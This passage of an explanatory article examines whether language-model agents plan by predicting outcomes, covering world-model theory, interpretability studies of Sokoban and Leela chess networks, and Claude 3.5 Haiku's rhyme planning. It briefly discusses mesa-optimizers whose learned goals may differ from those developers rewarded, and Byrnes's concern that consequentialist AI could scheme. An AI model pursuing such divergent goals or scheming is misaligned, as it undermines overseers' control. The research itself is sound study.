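# Whether language-model agents plan by predicting the outcomes of their actions

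## What planning by predicted outcomes is and how it can be detected

In artificial intelligence, planning means choosing what to do by first working out what the available actions would lead to. A chess program plans in this sense when it calculates the positions that would follow from its legal moves and plays the move with the best prospects. A thermostat does not plan, because it switches the heating on when the room falls below a set temperature, without computing how warm the room will be in an hour.

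It is harder to tell whether large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, plan by predicting outcomes. Their developers first train them to predict the next piece of text in an enormous body of writing, then adjust them with further training, some of which rewards successful answers. Companies also run them as agents, in which the model's text triggers real actions such as editing a file or sending a message. Such agents complete long tasks for which a person would make a plan, but this does not show that the model makes one. It may predict where its actions lead and choose accordingly, or it may produce whatever action usually comes next in similar situations. On most everyday tasks, an observer would see similar behavior in either case.

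### The terms and the formula

A world model, in the narrow sense used here, predicts the state that follows from a given state and action. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) also uses the term this way. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) applies it more broadly, to any learned representation of an environment's structure, state or dynamics. The difference matters for planning because a network may perfectly represent where every piece is on a board and still be unable to compute how a move would change the board.

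A policy is whatever turns an agent's situation and task into an action. A model-free policy uses a learned mapping from situations to actions, without predicting outcomes. In model-based planning, the agent uses a world model to predict the results of several possible actions, then compares those results to choose an action. The planning is consequentialist if the choice depends on the value the agent places on the results. (The term does not refer to a moral theory here.) An agent that predicts where two roads lead, and then takes the one whose destination most resembles an example from its training, is doing model-based planning that is not consequentialist.

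In its simplest form the consequentialist rule is

$$a^{*}=\arg\max_{a}\;\sum_{s'}\hat{P}(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s')$$

Here $s$ is the present state, $a$ is an action the agent could take, and $s'$ is a state that might come next. $\hat{P}(s'\mid s,a)$ is the world model's estimate of the probability that $s'$ follows if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$; the hat marks it as an estimate. $V(s')$ is a number for how good $s'$ would be. Multiplying each possible next state's probability by its value and adding the results, as $\sum$ indicates, gives the action's expected value. "Arg max" picks out $a^{*}$, the action with the largest expected value.

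For plans of more than one step, $V(s')$ must be the best value the agent can achieve from $s'$ onward, which means applying the same rule again from there. The computation grows quickly with the length of the plan. With only two actions available at each step, there are 1,024 possible sequences of ten actions, so practical planners stop the search early and use a learned estimate of the value from that point on. Another common way to reduce computation is model predictive control, which Zhu describes, in which the agent plans a limited distance ahead, carries out only the first action, and then plans again from the resulting state.

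### Two roads and a change of value

Suppose an agent stands at a fork. The left road leads to a bakery with probability 0.8, and the right road leads to a café with probability 0.9. Otherwise, each road ends at a locked gate. The bakery is worth 10 to the agent, the café 6, and a gate nothing. The expected value is 0.8 × 10 = 8 for the left road and 0.9 × 6 = 5.4 for the right, so the agent goes left.

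Now the bakery runs out of bread and its value drops to 2. An agent that plans by the formula puts in the new number and gets 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 for the left road against 5.4 for the right. It turns right on its next trip, without any new experience of either road.

A model-free agent may have behaved identically up to this point, but it has stored only a score for each action, 8 for "left" and 5.4 for "right", with no record of why left was good. It therefore can't use the news about the bakery. It goes left again and collects a poor reward, and a typical learning rule then moves the stored score a fifth of the way towards that reward. If every trip yields the new average of 1.6, the score for "left" falls from 8 to 6.72, then to 5.70, then to 4.88. The agent changes roads only after the third trip, when the score has dropped below 5.4.

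Animal psychologists have used this contrast since around 1980 in a test called outcome devaluation. An experimenter trains a hungry rat to press a lever for food pellets. The experimenter then makes the pellets unappealing while the rat is away from the lever, either by letting it eat its fill of them or by pairing them with a drug that makes it ill. When the rat returns to the lever, pressing it delivers nothing, so the rat cannot learn from new results. A rat that presses less from the start must be combining two things it learned separately, that pressing brings pellets and that pellets are now unappealing. A rat that keeps pressing as before is acting from habit, which long training tends to produce.

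The test is harder to interpret when the subject is a language model. The experimenter usually states the new value in the prompt, the text the model receives, and a model-free policy can treat that statement as part of its situation. The training text surely includes thousands of stories in which somebody hears that a shop has closed and goes elsewhere. A model could turn right at the fork by following that pattern, without predicting where either road ends. An immediate switch is therefore stronger evidence of planning when the map and payoffs are invented and the correct choice differs from what people in stories usually do.

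### Four marks of planning

The fork also shows what has to be present inside an agent, or inside a larger system containing it, before "planning" is the right word:

1. The agent represents an outcome. Something in it stands for the bakery before it gets there.
2. Its predictions depend on the action. "Left" leads to the bakery and "right" to the café; a general expectation that bread is coming would not do.
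3. It compares alternatives, so that both 8 and 5.4 figure somewhere in the calculation.
4. The comparison causes the choice. Reverse the comparison and the agent takes the other road.

Each mark can occur without the next. A person humming a familiar tune has the final note in mind and steers towards it without considering any other ending, so they show the first mark but not the third. An agent may also compare its options carefully and then act on habit, so it lacks the fourth. This is a real possibility for models that write out reasons before they act.

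The fourth mark is also the hardest to observe, because it concerns what would have happened had the comparison come out differently.

### Where the planning can sit

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. To produce one token, the computer converts the text so far into long lists of numbers and sends them once through the network's layers, usually several dozen, in what is called a forward pass. The weights, which are numbers set during training, determine how each layer transforms what it receives, and the intermediate results are called activations. The pass produces a probability for every token in the model's vocabulary. The surrounding program picks one token, adds it to the text, and runs the network again.

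A language model could plan while committing to one token at a time, just as a chess player plans while committing to one move at a time. The constraint is depth, because one forward pass allows only as many successive steps of calculation as the model has layers. This rules out long step-by-step searches within a single pass. Two mechanisms loosen this limit. Later passes can use the activations computed at earlier tokens, so a calculation may continue across several passes. The model can also write an intermediate result into the text and read it back.

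Planning could therefore happen in three places. It may be latent, carried out in the model's activations by mechanisms learned in training, with no trace in the text. It may happen in the written reasoning, where the model lists its options, predicts what each would lead to, and picks one. Or an outside program, called a scaffold, may supply it. *Reasoning via Planning* and *Tree of Thoughts* are two well-known scaffolds. *LLM-Based World Models Can Make Decisions Solely, but Rigorous Evaluations Are Needed* (2026) describes the language model's role in them as that of a world model, which predicts the result of a step while the scaffold runs the search.

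What a successful test shows depends on which part of the system does the planning. A network that predicts outcomes fairly well, combined with a search program, will show all four marks of planning. That is good evidence that the combined system plans, but ordinary code does the comparing and choosing, and the network might do neither when run alone. Written reasoning is an intermediate case, because the model produces the text, but the text may not determine the action.

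### Behaviour, probes and interventions

Behavioural evidence is the easiest to collect. Researchers give a model tasks that seem to require planning and count the successes. But different mechanisms can produce the same answers. The puzzle may have appeared in the model's training data, or the model may have learned a rule of thumb that works on puzzles of that size. Showing that an agent's choices fit some set of beliefs and values is also weak evidence of planning, because decision theorists have long had methods for constructing such a fit. Richens and colleagues point out that it may be possible to assign a world model and a utility function even to an agent that acts purely at random. Behaviour becomes informative when the experimenter designs a case in which planners and non-planners would act differently, as in the devaluation test.

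A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read one piece of information from a model's activations, such as which destination an agent is heading for. If the probe succeeds on new cases, the activations contain that information. The model may not use it, however, because a large network holds much information that does not affect a given output. The probe may also compute part of the answer itself. Since researchers choose what the probe looks for and supply the labelled examples, it can be unclear, as Richens and colleagues note, whether the world model is in the agent, in the probe, or in the two jointly. Researchers guard against this by keeping probes simple and by running the same probe on an untrained network, where it should fail.

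The strongest evidence comes from causal interventions, in which researchers alter a model's activations while it is running and check whether its behaviour changes as their account predicts. They can copy activations from one run into another (activation patching) or push them in a chosen direction (steering). At the fork, researchers would replace the activations that represent the bakery's value with those from a run in which the bakery is worth 2, without changing the prompt, and see whether the agent turns right. Researchers at Anthropic used interventions of this kind to show that its model Claude 3.5 Haiku chooses a rhyme before writing the line that ends in it.

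Interventions also have weaknesses. A forceful edit can push a network into a state it never reaches by itself, so the changed behaviour may reveal little about how the network normally works. Richens and colleagues worry that reading an intervention as evidence of a world model assumes the agent adapts sensibly when its picture of the world is altered, which is close to what the experiment was meant to establish. Swapping a represented goal and seeing the output change to match shows that the goal affects the output, but this covers only the first mark and part of the fourth. To find out whether the model weighed that goal against another, researchers also have to locate the other goal and intervene on the comparison.

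### Why researchers disagree

Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* (2026) describes two camps of doubters. Some think the structure of language models can never represent the world as people do, while others blame the training.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, is the best-known critic. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) reports that he defined a world model as a system that takes the current state and an imagined action and predicts the next state, which is the narrow sense above. He said that almost none of today's agents can predict the outcomes of their actions, and called this "a very bad way to produce an action". He proposes training on video, sensor readings and other noisy data, which he says language-model developers tend to ignore. Gamble's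 *AI for the Real World*, an interview published by an investor in LeCun's company AMI Labs, gives the underlying view that systems that learn to predict sequences of discrete tokens have no understanding of the world.

LeCun has a stake in this debate, since AMI Labs has raised more than $1 billion to build the alternative. His case is also stronger for some agents than for others. *LeCun at RAISE* (French Tech Journal, 2026) reports that at a conference later in 2026 he granted that language models can write code and pass the bar exam, but called them useless for "real signals" such as video from industrial sensors. That objection may be decisive for a household robot, but an agent that edits software works with files and error messages, which a system that predicts text well might also predict well. The lecture's general claim that agents cannot foresee the results of their actions needs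 to be tested in the environments where agents work.

In a public report supported by Open Philanthropy, Jennifer Lin used benchmark results to assess whether language models can do model-based planning. Lin concluded that models up to GPT-4 probably could not do it for more than a trivial number of steps, even where the states were very simple. Reasoning models, which write at length before answering, probably could not do it even over relatively simple states, at least up to OpenAI's o1, released in 2024. That conclusion relied on early scores, and later models do far better on planning benchmarks. Lin also warned that the benchmarks track planning only imperfectly. The report's more lasting suggestion is that the bottleneck is the complexity of the states. A model that can compress a state into a few tokens can write down each predicted state and continue from there, but written reasoning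 will not help much if the states are too complex to compress this way.

Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher, argues in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026) that only two explanations of competent behaviour work in practice. One is consequentialism, which he defines as having desires about the future and searching for actions that fulfil them. The other is imitative learning, in which developers train a system to predict what a skilled human would do and the system then does that. Byrnes attributes the competence of human brains to consequentialism, along with that of a hypothetical "brain-like" AI that would use the same algorithms. He attributes the competence of today's language models almost entirely to imitative learning. When a language model produces a clever step in a plan, he writes in *Foom & Doom 2*, the explanation is "99%" that humans would produce that step in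 similar circumstances.

Byrnes supports the figure with an example, which he calls somewhat made up, of a model attempting a difficult mathematical proof. Before any training, its chance of producing the right answer is 1 in 10⁵⁰. The chance rises to 0.1% after training on text, 1% after training on people's or another AI's preferences, and 30% after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Training on text accounts for about 156 of the roughly 164 doublings in the odds of success, or 95%. On these numbers, the later training mostly selects among patterns already there. Byrnes adds that the rule of thumb could fail if reinforcement learning grows enough, and that people should then worry more about scheming, because he thinks an AI's danger comes from its consequentialist part.

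The arithmetic traces where an ability came from but not how it works when the model runs, which leaves room for the opposing view. Human writing is full of people who plan, and a system that has to predict a good planner's next move may do best by working out what that planner would work out. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026), an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, makes the general argument by comparing training to evolution. Evolution shaped the human brain for survival and reproduction, yet somebody doing long division is not thinking about either. Similarly, a language model trained to predict the next token can develop any machinery that helps it do so, quite possibly a world model. Alexander gives the example of how Claude predicts where a line of text will break. Anthropic's researchers found that the model represents the position in the line as a point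 on a curve in six-dimensional space, and compares positions by rotating the curve. The model learned this calculation purely because it improved prediction, but the calculation concerns the length of a line and involves no choice among actions.

Byrnes would accept some of this. In the discussion under the 2026 post, he rejects the "stochastic parrot" label and grants that language models draw on deep knowledge as they run. He claims, more narrowly, that they have no equivalent of the way people keep learning over months and years. That claim is compatible with a model planning within a single task.

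The best support for the opposing view is a mathematical result. Richens and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, consider an agent that accepts goals and acts on them in a simple kind of environment, with finitely many states, all of them visible to the agent and reachable from one another. Goals can be chains of sub-goals, and the number of links in the chain is the goal's depth. The agent need not be perfect. It need only succeed, on all goals up to depth $n$, at least $(1-\delta)$ times as often as the best possible agent would. The theorem is that anyone who can query such an agent can recover the environment's true transition probabilities $P$ from its choices alone, with an error no larger than

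$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

If a transition happens half the time and an agent does at least 90% as well as the best agent on goals up to depth 50, the error is at most about 0.11. For goals up to depth 500, it is at most about 0.03.

The proof works by giving the agent either-or goals and observing which option it pursues. At the fork, for example, the agent could bet that in ten trips down the left road it will reach the bakery more than $k$ times, or that it will reach it at most $k$ times. As $k$ rises from 0, a competent agent chooses "more than" up to $k=7$ and "at most" from $k=8$, which shows that the probability of reaching the bakery is near 0.8. Richens and colleagues also tested a simplified version on trained agents in a random environment of 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the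 method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error that shrank as the agents mastered deeper goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to less general agents and to environments they can only partly observe.

If an agent succeeds at a wide range of long tasks, it is hard to maintain that it has learned nothing about what its actions do. But Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent can be perfect at goals due on its very next step without having learned any of the probabilities of its actions' outcomes. The case for a world model in language-model agents therefore depends on how well they do over many steps and many goals, which people can measure.

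But a world model in this sense is information that an outsider could extract from the policy. A table listing the right action for every state and goal would satisfy the theorem, even though looking up an entry involves no prediction or comparison. Richens and colleagues say they prove that a world model exists in the policy, not that the agent uses it to plan. Quanta Magazine reported in September 2025 that researchers looking inside language models for one coherent model, such as a model of an Othello board, had so far found collections of partial rules of thumb, some of which may contradict each other. Together, such rules can produce good behaviour and perhaps contain most of the information the theorem requires. Only research on a network's internals can settle whether it uses any of these rules to predict an action's result before the action is taken.

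## Two game-playing networks whose planning has been traced

The most complete account of planning inside a neural network comes from work on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a small grid and onto target squares. The player can't pull boxes, so a single push into a corner can make a level unsolvable. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained a network on about 900,000 levels with four boxes each. The network earned reward for getting boxes onto targets and lost a little reward with every step.

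Guez and colleagues used model-free training, which means they gave the network no simulator to search with and never trained it to predict the next board. This training doesn't settle whether the finished network is a model-free policy or has learned to make its own predictions. The network solved 99% of new levels, while the networks with specialised planning machinery that they trained in the same way reached at most 84%. It also solved about 5% more medium-difficulty levels when they made it wait a few steps before its first move. They counted these results as signs of planning, but they defined planning by behaviour and did not look for a mechanism.

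Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, examined a network of the same design. They trained probes to predict, for each square, which way the agent would next push a box off it. The probes were far more accurate when given the network's activations than when given the raw board, so they relied on computation the network had already done. The researchers then built levels with a short and a long route and edited the activations to favour the long one. When they edited the route of a box, the network solved the level by the long route in 56% to 81% of cases, depending on the layer, compared with 4% to 32% for random edits of similar size.

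Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, did similar work on harder levels. Their probe could predict more than 90% of box movements 50 steps ahead. But they found no place where the network scored several plans and picked the best, and concluded, with low confidence, that it did not search in this sense. At that point there was good evidence that a plan drove the network's behaviour, but not that the network compared plans.

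### How the Sokoban network builds a plan

Some of the same researchers later worked out much of the network's algorithm from its weights (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025, *Interpreting learned search*). The network has three layers, which run three times before each move. Each layer has 32 channels, which are grids with one number for each square of the board. Of the 96 channels, 59 hold future moves, and the researchers call these path channels. A high number on a square in a "box-right" channel means the agent is going to push a box to the right from that square. Neighbouring squares with high numbers trace a route.

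Short-term path channels cover roughly the next ten moves, and long-term ones cover the moves from ten to fifty steps ahead. When two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions, the network keeps the later push in a long-term channel until the agent has made the earlier one, and then transfers it to a short-term channel.

Suppose a box sits above and to the left of its target, with two equally short routes, down then right or right then down. The network first marks short pieces of path at the box and at the target. It then lengthens them with kernels, small grids of weights that compute a square's new number from the numbers around it. The kernel for "right" copies a high number one square to the right, where a pushed box would land. Weaker kernels start turns in the path. Other kernels work backward from the target, marking squares from which a box could arrive. The two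 pieces form a complete route when they meet.

These kernels amount to a simple world model, because they encode how each push changes a box's position. However, the network handles each box separately and has no single representation of the whole board after a push.

Paths often run into walls. A wall square produces a negative number, and the same kernels that extend a path carry this number back along it. This erases the path until another direction can take over. The researchers traced this on a 20 × 20 level in which the path growing back from the target reaches a dead end. The negative numbers spread back to an earlier fork, and the network tried the other branch. When the researchers forced the numbers at the wall to be positive, the network drew a route straight through the wall.

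The network must also choose between routes that both work. In the example, the box's square has similar numbers in the "down" and "right" channels. Each channel strengthens itself and suppresses the other, so a slight lead quickly grows until only one route remains. Here the weights favour "down", which breaks the tie. A few other channels then pick out the move planned for the agent's square, and the output layer selects it.

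### Testing the account

To test whether the path channels carry the plan, Taufeeque and colleagues erased what these channels had retained from earlier steps and left the current step's computation alone. The solve rate fell by 57.6% of its original value, so a network that had solved 70 levels in 100 would now solve about 30. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered the solve rate by 10.5%. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels still lowered it by 41.3%, so the larger number of path channels doesn't fully explain the gap.

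They also edited the channels to indicate a different move, at 10,000 points taken from ordinary play. Editing the box-movement channels redirected the agent in 86.3% of cases. Editing the agent-movement channels redirected it in only 53.2%, partly because these channels have no influence while the agent is pushing a box, and the sample included such moments. Edits made with the 2024 probes redirected the agent in 82.5% and 20.7% of cases, respectively. According to the 2025 paper, the probes had assigned some weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan.

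Another experiment bears directly on whether a comparison causes the choice. The researchers made a level with a route of 13 squares and a route of 7, and started the network with both routes partly drawn inside it. When each route lacked two squares, the network took the longer one. When the longer route lacked three squares and the shorter one two, it took the shorter. The board was the same both times, and the only difference was how much of the longer route was already drawn. This is a single level, but the experiment is very close to the test for the fourth mark, in which reversing the comparison reverses the action.

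The experiment also shows that the network compares routes crudely. The reward penalises every step, so an ideal planner would count steps. This network instead takes whichever route connects first and most strongly. That is usually the shorter one, because paths grow only one square at a time, but the path channels don't measure length. Every target is also worth the same, so the network never had to choose between a better outcome and a more likely one, as the agent at the fork did.

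With those reservations, the Sokoban network has all four marks. It represents routes that end on targets, its kernels make different predictions for different pushes, alternative routes compete, and the winning route determines the move. The planning is consequentialist in a thin sense, since reaching a target counts for a route and hitting a wall counts against it.

Taufeeque and colleagues go further and call the network a mesa-optimizer, a term that safety researchers introduced in 2019 for a trained system that itself pursues goals through internal reasoning. They worried that the learned goal may differ from the one the developers rewarded. The 13-square route shows that this network's goal does differ, though harmlessly. The mechanism seems to me better established than the claim that a pattern of competing path numbers is a "goal".

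The account is incomplete because the researchers could not interpret 21 of the channels and cannot explain when the network switches from one box to another. But they found the same kinds of channels and kernels in four more networks trained from different random starting points, so the mechanism is not specific to one training run.

It also allowed the researchers to repair a failure. The network had trained only on 10 × 10 boards, and it failed on a 40 × 40 version of the dead-end level because the path numbers faded after 10 to 15 squares. When the researchers multiplied the weights that maintain and update the channels by 1.2, the paths held their strength over longer distances and the network solved the level. A factor of 1.4 left the plan stuck in a loop.

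### Why waiting helps

The mechanism explains why Guez and colleagues had found that extra thinking time helped. Paths need several rounds of computation to grow, and an agent that moves before they connect may push a box somewhere it can't be recovered from. In the 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues found that six idle steps at the start raised the success rate by 4.7%. The network solved some levels only with this extra time. Without it, the network pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early on those levels.

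The network sometimes gains time to plan by walking in a circle without touching a box, although every step reduces its reward. It does this mostly at the start of a level. Making it stay idle for six steps removed about 75% of these early circles. During the circles, the plan the probe read from the activations improved about 60% faster per step than at comparable moments elsewhere.

### Look-ahead in the chess network Leela

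Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that normally combines a neural network with a separate search program. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network without the search program, so it chooses a move in one forward pass. The network is a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, and it treats each of the 64 squares much as a language model treats a token.

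The researchers chose about 22,500 puzzles that Leela solves and a weaker network does not, so that a simple rule of thumb would be less likely to solve them. In a typical example, White sacrifices a knight, Black captures it, and White checkmates with a rook. The researchers asked whether the rook move, the third in the sequence, already plays a part when Leela chooses the knight move.

The researchers answered this question with activation patching. They altered a detail of each position, such as the presence of one piece, and patched in the resulting activations one square at a time. Patching the square where the third move would land, in a middle layer, reduced the odds of the correct first move by an average amount that would lower a 50% probability to 13%. Patching the most important unrelated square had less than a third of that effect, measured in log odds.

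They also found a component that carries information from the landing square of the third move to that of the first. Setting one number in this component to zero, out of about 1.5 million such numbers in the network, had a large effect in more than a tenth of the puzzles. A probe predicted the third move's landing square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on an untrained copy of the network.

This is strong evidence for the first mark and good evidence for the second, because other components of the network compute what a piece could do from the square it would reach. But Jenner and colleagues followed only one line of play and did not test whether Leela compares it with others. They also selected positions where look-ahead was likely, so the results don't show how often Leela uses it in ordinary games.

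*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) addressed both the length of the look-ahead and the missing comparison. Counting each player's turn as one move, Cruz found traces of the fifth and seventh moves, though the trace of the seventh was faint. For the comparison, he used 609 puzzles with two roughly equal continuations. Disrupting the third move of one continuation often made Leela more likely to start the other.

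That result suggests that Leela follows both lines, but it is weaker evidence of how Leela compares them. The probabilities of all legal moves must add up to one, so lowering the score of one move raises the probability of the others. Two separate look-aheads, each feeding the score of its own first move, would therefore produce the same result. That would still be a minimal comparison, made at the output. Cruz concedes that his methods cannot definitively distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

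### When Leela finds the right move and plays another

Leela falls short on the fourth mark. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read off the move Leela would play if it stopped after each layer. In 8,648 difficult puzzles, an intermediate layer produced the winning move but the final output was a different move. They repeated the 2024 tests on these puzzles and found that the look-ahead worked much as usual, but the last layers overrode it, typically replacing a sacrifice with a quiet move.

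The researchers attribute these errors to a learned bias towards safe play, which helps Leela in most games. When they edited the activations to give less weight to the opponent's threats, Leela solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had previously got wrong in this way. But the edit may not have worked only by stopping the bias from overriding the look-ahead. On a general set of puzzles, the edited network also solved 34.4% of those that no layer had solved before. Puzzle solutions are often sacrifices, so a push towards aggressive moves will often help by itself.

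Leela has a second output, which estimates the chance of winning from a given position. In 97% of the overridden puzzles, this estimate is higher after the correct move than after the move Leela actually plays. An outside program that compared the network's estimates for the two positions would therefore nearly always have picked the correct move. Leela's own choice does not reliably follow from such a comparison, and its look-ahead is one of several influences on the move.

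### What carries over to language models

The Sokoban work shows that model-free training can produce an internal planner. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of such planning in a network with a different architecture, and in a simplified version of Pac-Man. A system may therefore be able to plan even if its developers never built in a world model or a search procedure, because training that rewards only results can create both, at least in rudimentary form.

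Leela's developers trained this version to match the moves favoured by an earlier Leela running a full search, and it developed some look-ahead by imitating that planner. This counts against the sharp division Byrnes draws between imitation and planning, and suggests that predicting a planner's choices can teach a network part of the planner's calculation. But Leela learned from the output of a search on every position, whereas the human writing that language models learn from contains plans of very uneven quality and usually leaves out most of the alternatives the writer considered.

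Neither result shows that language models plan. The Sokoban network's memory has the same shape as the board, and one small kernel can describe a push to the right on every square. A language model given a Sokoban puzzle receives a string of characters, in which vertically adjacent squares may be far apart. The Sokoban network also carries its hidden state forward from move to move, and it was trained for two billion steps on a single game with fixed rules and a fully visible board. A language model learns mainly from text on many subjects, where memorised patterns may often be enough without planning. Leela's architecture is closer to a language model's, but it processes all 64 squares at once and does not generate a sequence of tokens. Jenner and colleagues warn against drawing immediate conclusions about language models from their results.

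Plans are also easier to look for in these networks than in a language model. The researchers could guess where a plan would be because a future move belongs to a particular square and the network keeps separate activations for each square. They also knew the correct continuation, from the puzzle's solution or from watching the agent finish the level. A language model has no such board, so researchers must first find out where, and in what form, it might represent something it has not yet written.

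## How Claude 3.5 Haiku chooses a rhyme before writing the line

The best-known evidence that a language model plans ahead comes from a two-line poem. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. They found that the model has candidate rhymes ready when the first line ends, then writes a second line that leads to one of them. They had set out to show that the model did not plan its rhymes, according to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025).

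The researchers could find something they did not expect because their method, unlike a probe, does not require a guess about what to look for. They broke the whole computation into parts and then examined the parts that mattered for a given word.

### Replacing neurons with features

Each layer of a language model has two main components. Attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones. A block of artificial neurons, called the multi-layer perceptron (MLP), then processes the information at each token separately. Single neurons are hard to interpret because they often respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it has to spread each concept over many of them.

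Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, worked around this by training a second network, a transcoder, to reproduce the MLPs' outputs from the same inputs, using a much larger set of units called features. The training penalises both errors in the outputs and having many features active at once. As a result, a feature often represents something a person can recognise, such as a word, a sound or a topic. Researchers label each feature by reading the passages that activate it most and checking which output words it promotes.

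The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token. Each feature reads the model's activations at one layer and can contribute to the imitated MLP output at that layer and all later ones. The imitated output at layer $\ell$ is therefore a sum over all layers up to that point:

$$\hat{y}^{\ell}=\sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell}W^{\ell'\to\ell}\,a^{\ell'}$$

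Here $a^{\ell'}$ lists how active each feature at layer $\ell'$ is, and $W^{\ell'\to\ell}$ contains the learned weights that determine how those features affect layer $\ell$. Letting features affect several layers directly keeps the explanation short, because researchers would otherwise often have to follow a chain of nearly identical features, each passing the same information to the next layer.

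Replacing the MLPs with the transcoder produces a model that is easier to interpret than the original but only approximates it. In tests on a small 18-layer research model, the replacement's top choice for the next token matched the original's on half of the prompts. To study a particular prompt, the researchers copy the original's attention patterns, which record how strongly each token drew on each earlier one, into the replacement. They also add an error term wherever the transcoder's output differs from the MLP's. The corrected model gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, but it may compute it differently. The error terms are also opaque, and they are not small, since the transcoder's normalised reconstruction error on Haiku was 21.7%.

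### Drawing the graph

An attribution graph is a diagram of which features drove which others on one prompt, ending at the token the model produced. With the attention patterns fixed, the influence of a source feature $s$ on a target feature $t$ is a simple product:

$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

One feature's contribution to another is its activation multiplied by the strength of the connection between them. The target feature becomes active when its incoming contributions add up to more than its threshold. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a feature for a rhyme sound has an activation of 4 and a connection of 0.5 to a feature for the word "rabbit", so it contributes 2. If other features contribute −0.5 in total, the sum is 1.5, and the "rabbit" feature becomes active if its threshold is 1.

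Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections. An algorithm removes those that matter little for the output, which typically leaves a tenth of the features and other nodes and reduces the explained behaviour by about 20%. The researchers then group features with similar roles by hand. Anthropic says it takes a few hours to understand the circuits for a prompt of tens of words.

The graph describes the corrected replacement model, so it is a hypothesis about the original model. Lindsey and colleagues test it by intervening on the original. They suppress a feature by setting it to a negative multiple of its usual value, or inject one that was active on another prompt. Because the procedure holds certain layers fixed, some of the agreement between these tests and the graph is automatic, so they give most weight to changes in the text the model writes.

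### From "grab it" to "rabbit"

The prompt was "A rhyming couplet" followed by a first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Haiku produced the most likely token at each step, which gave the second line "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

Important parts of the graph ran through the newline token, the character that ends the first line. The researchers had expected Claude 3.5 Haiku to improvise, writing a sensible second line without regard to the rhyme and choosing a word that fitted both the meaning and the sound only at the end. The graph would then have had one path for meaning and another for sound, meeting at the final word.

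At "it", features for the word activate features for rhyming with "eet", "it" or "et". On the newline, these rhyme features activate features for specific words, including "rabbit" and "habit". When only the last word of the poem is missing, these word features activate others that promote saying "rabbit", and the model writes it. The "rabbit" and "habit" features are active only on the newline, and attention carries their information forward to the later positions where it has an effect.

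Lindsey and colleagues also found the same "rabbit" features in the middle of the line, when they drew a separate graph for the word "like". These features promote others that are usually active before comparisons such as "like a", which in turn promote "like". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model chose a different transition that suited "habit".

In writing the couplet, the model therefore does two things that are often called planning and that an improvising model would not do. In forward planning, the model represents a future word, and that representation later causes it to write the word. In backward planning, it chooses the words in between so that they lead to the future word.

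### Changing the planned word

Lindsey and colleagues next edited the features at the newline and had the model write the whole second line again. When they suppressed "rabbit", it wrote a line ending in "habit", and when they injected a "green" feature from another poem, the line ended in "green". They drew 500 samples per experiment to estimate how likely each ending was.

In the most informative test, the researchers suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" and injected "green" at one token at a time, and measured the effect on the last word. Only the edit at the newline had any effect. This helps to rule out the possibility that the "green" feature simply makes the model more likely to write "green" next, because the edit should then have worked best just before the last word.

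Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, points out that this test covers a single poem and that the original paper gives no figure for the strength of the steering. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that they typically try an intervention at several layers and use the one with the largest effect. The newline result is clear, but it is hard to judge how far the edit pushed the model from its normal state.

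In a broader test on a random sample of 25 poems, the researchers injected "rabbit" or "green" at the planning position, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. They don't report how often the lines end in those words without the injection, but it is surely rare.

One poem began "The silver moon casts its gentle light", and without any injection the model's second line ended in "night". With "green" injected, the model wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". If the injection had affected only the choice of the last word, it would not explain the mention of a meadow. One of the published successes for "rabbit" ends in "hare", so the feature seems to represent the idea of the animal as well as the word.

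However, neither "green" nor "rabbit" rhymes with "light". The model wrote a sensible line ending in the injected word, but the line no longer rhymed, even though rhyming was the reason to choose an ending early.

Anthropic later studied the same couplet in a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of the model to describe an activation in words and another to turn the description back into an activation. The description at the newline was rambling, and such descriptions often contain invented details, but it repeatedly mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description. They then converted the original and edited descriptions back into activations and steered the model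 with the difference between them. "Mouse" and "house" became the most common line endings, with about equal frequency.

The steering worked only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd, such as one ending "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Still, this method does not depend on a transcoder, so it is useful confirmation that something at the newline influences the rhyme. The failures may mean that the plan is also stored in other layers or tokens, which a single edit does not change.

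### How much the finding covers

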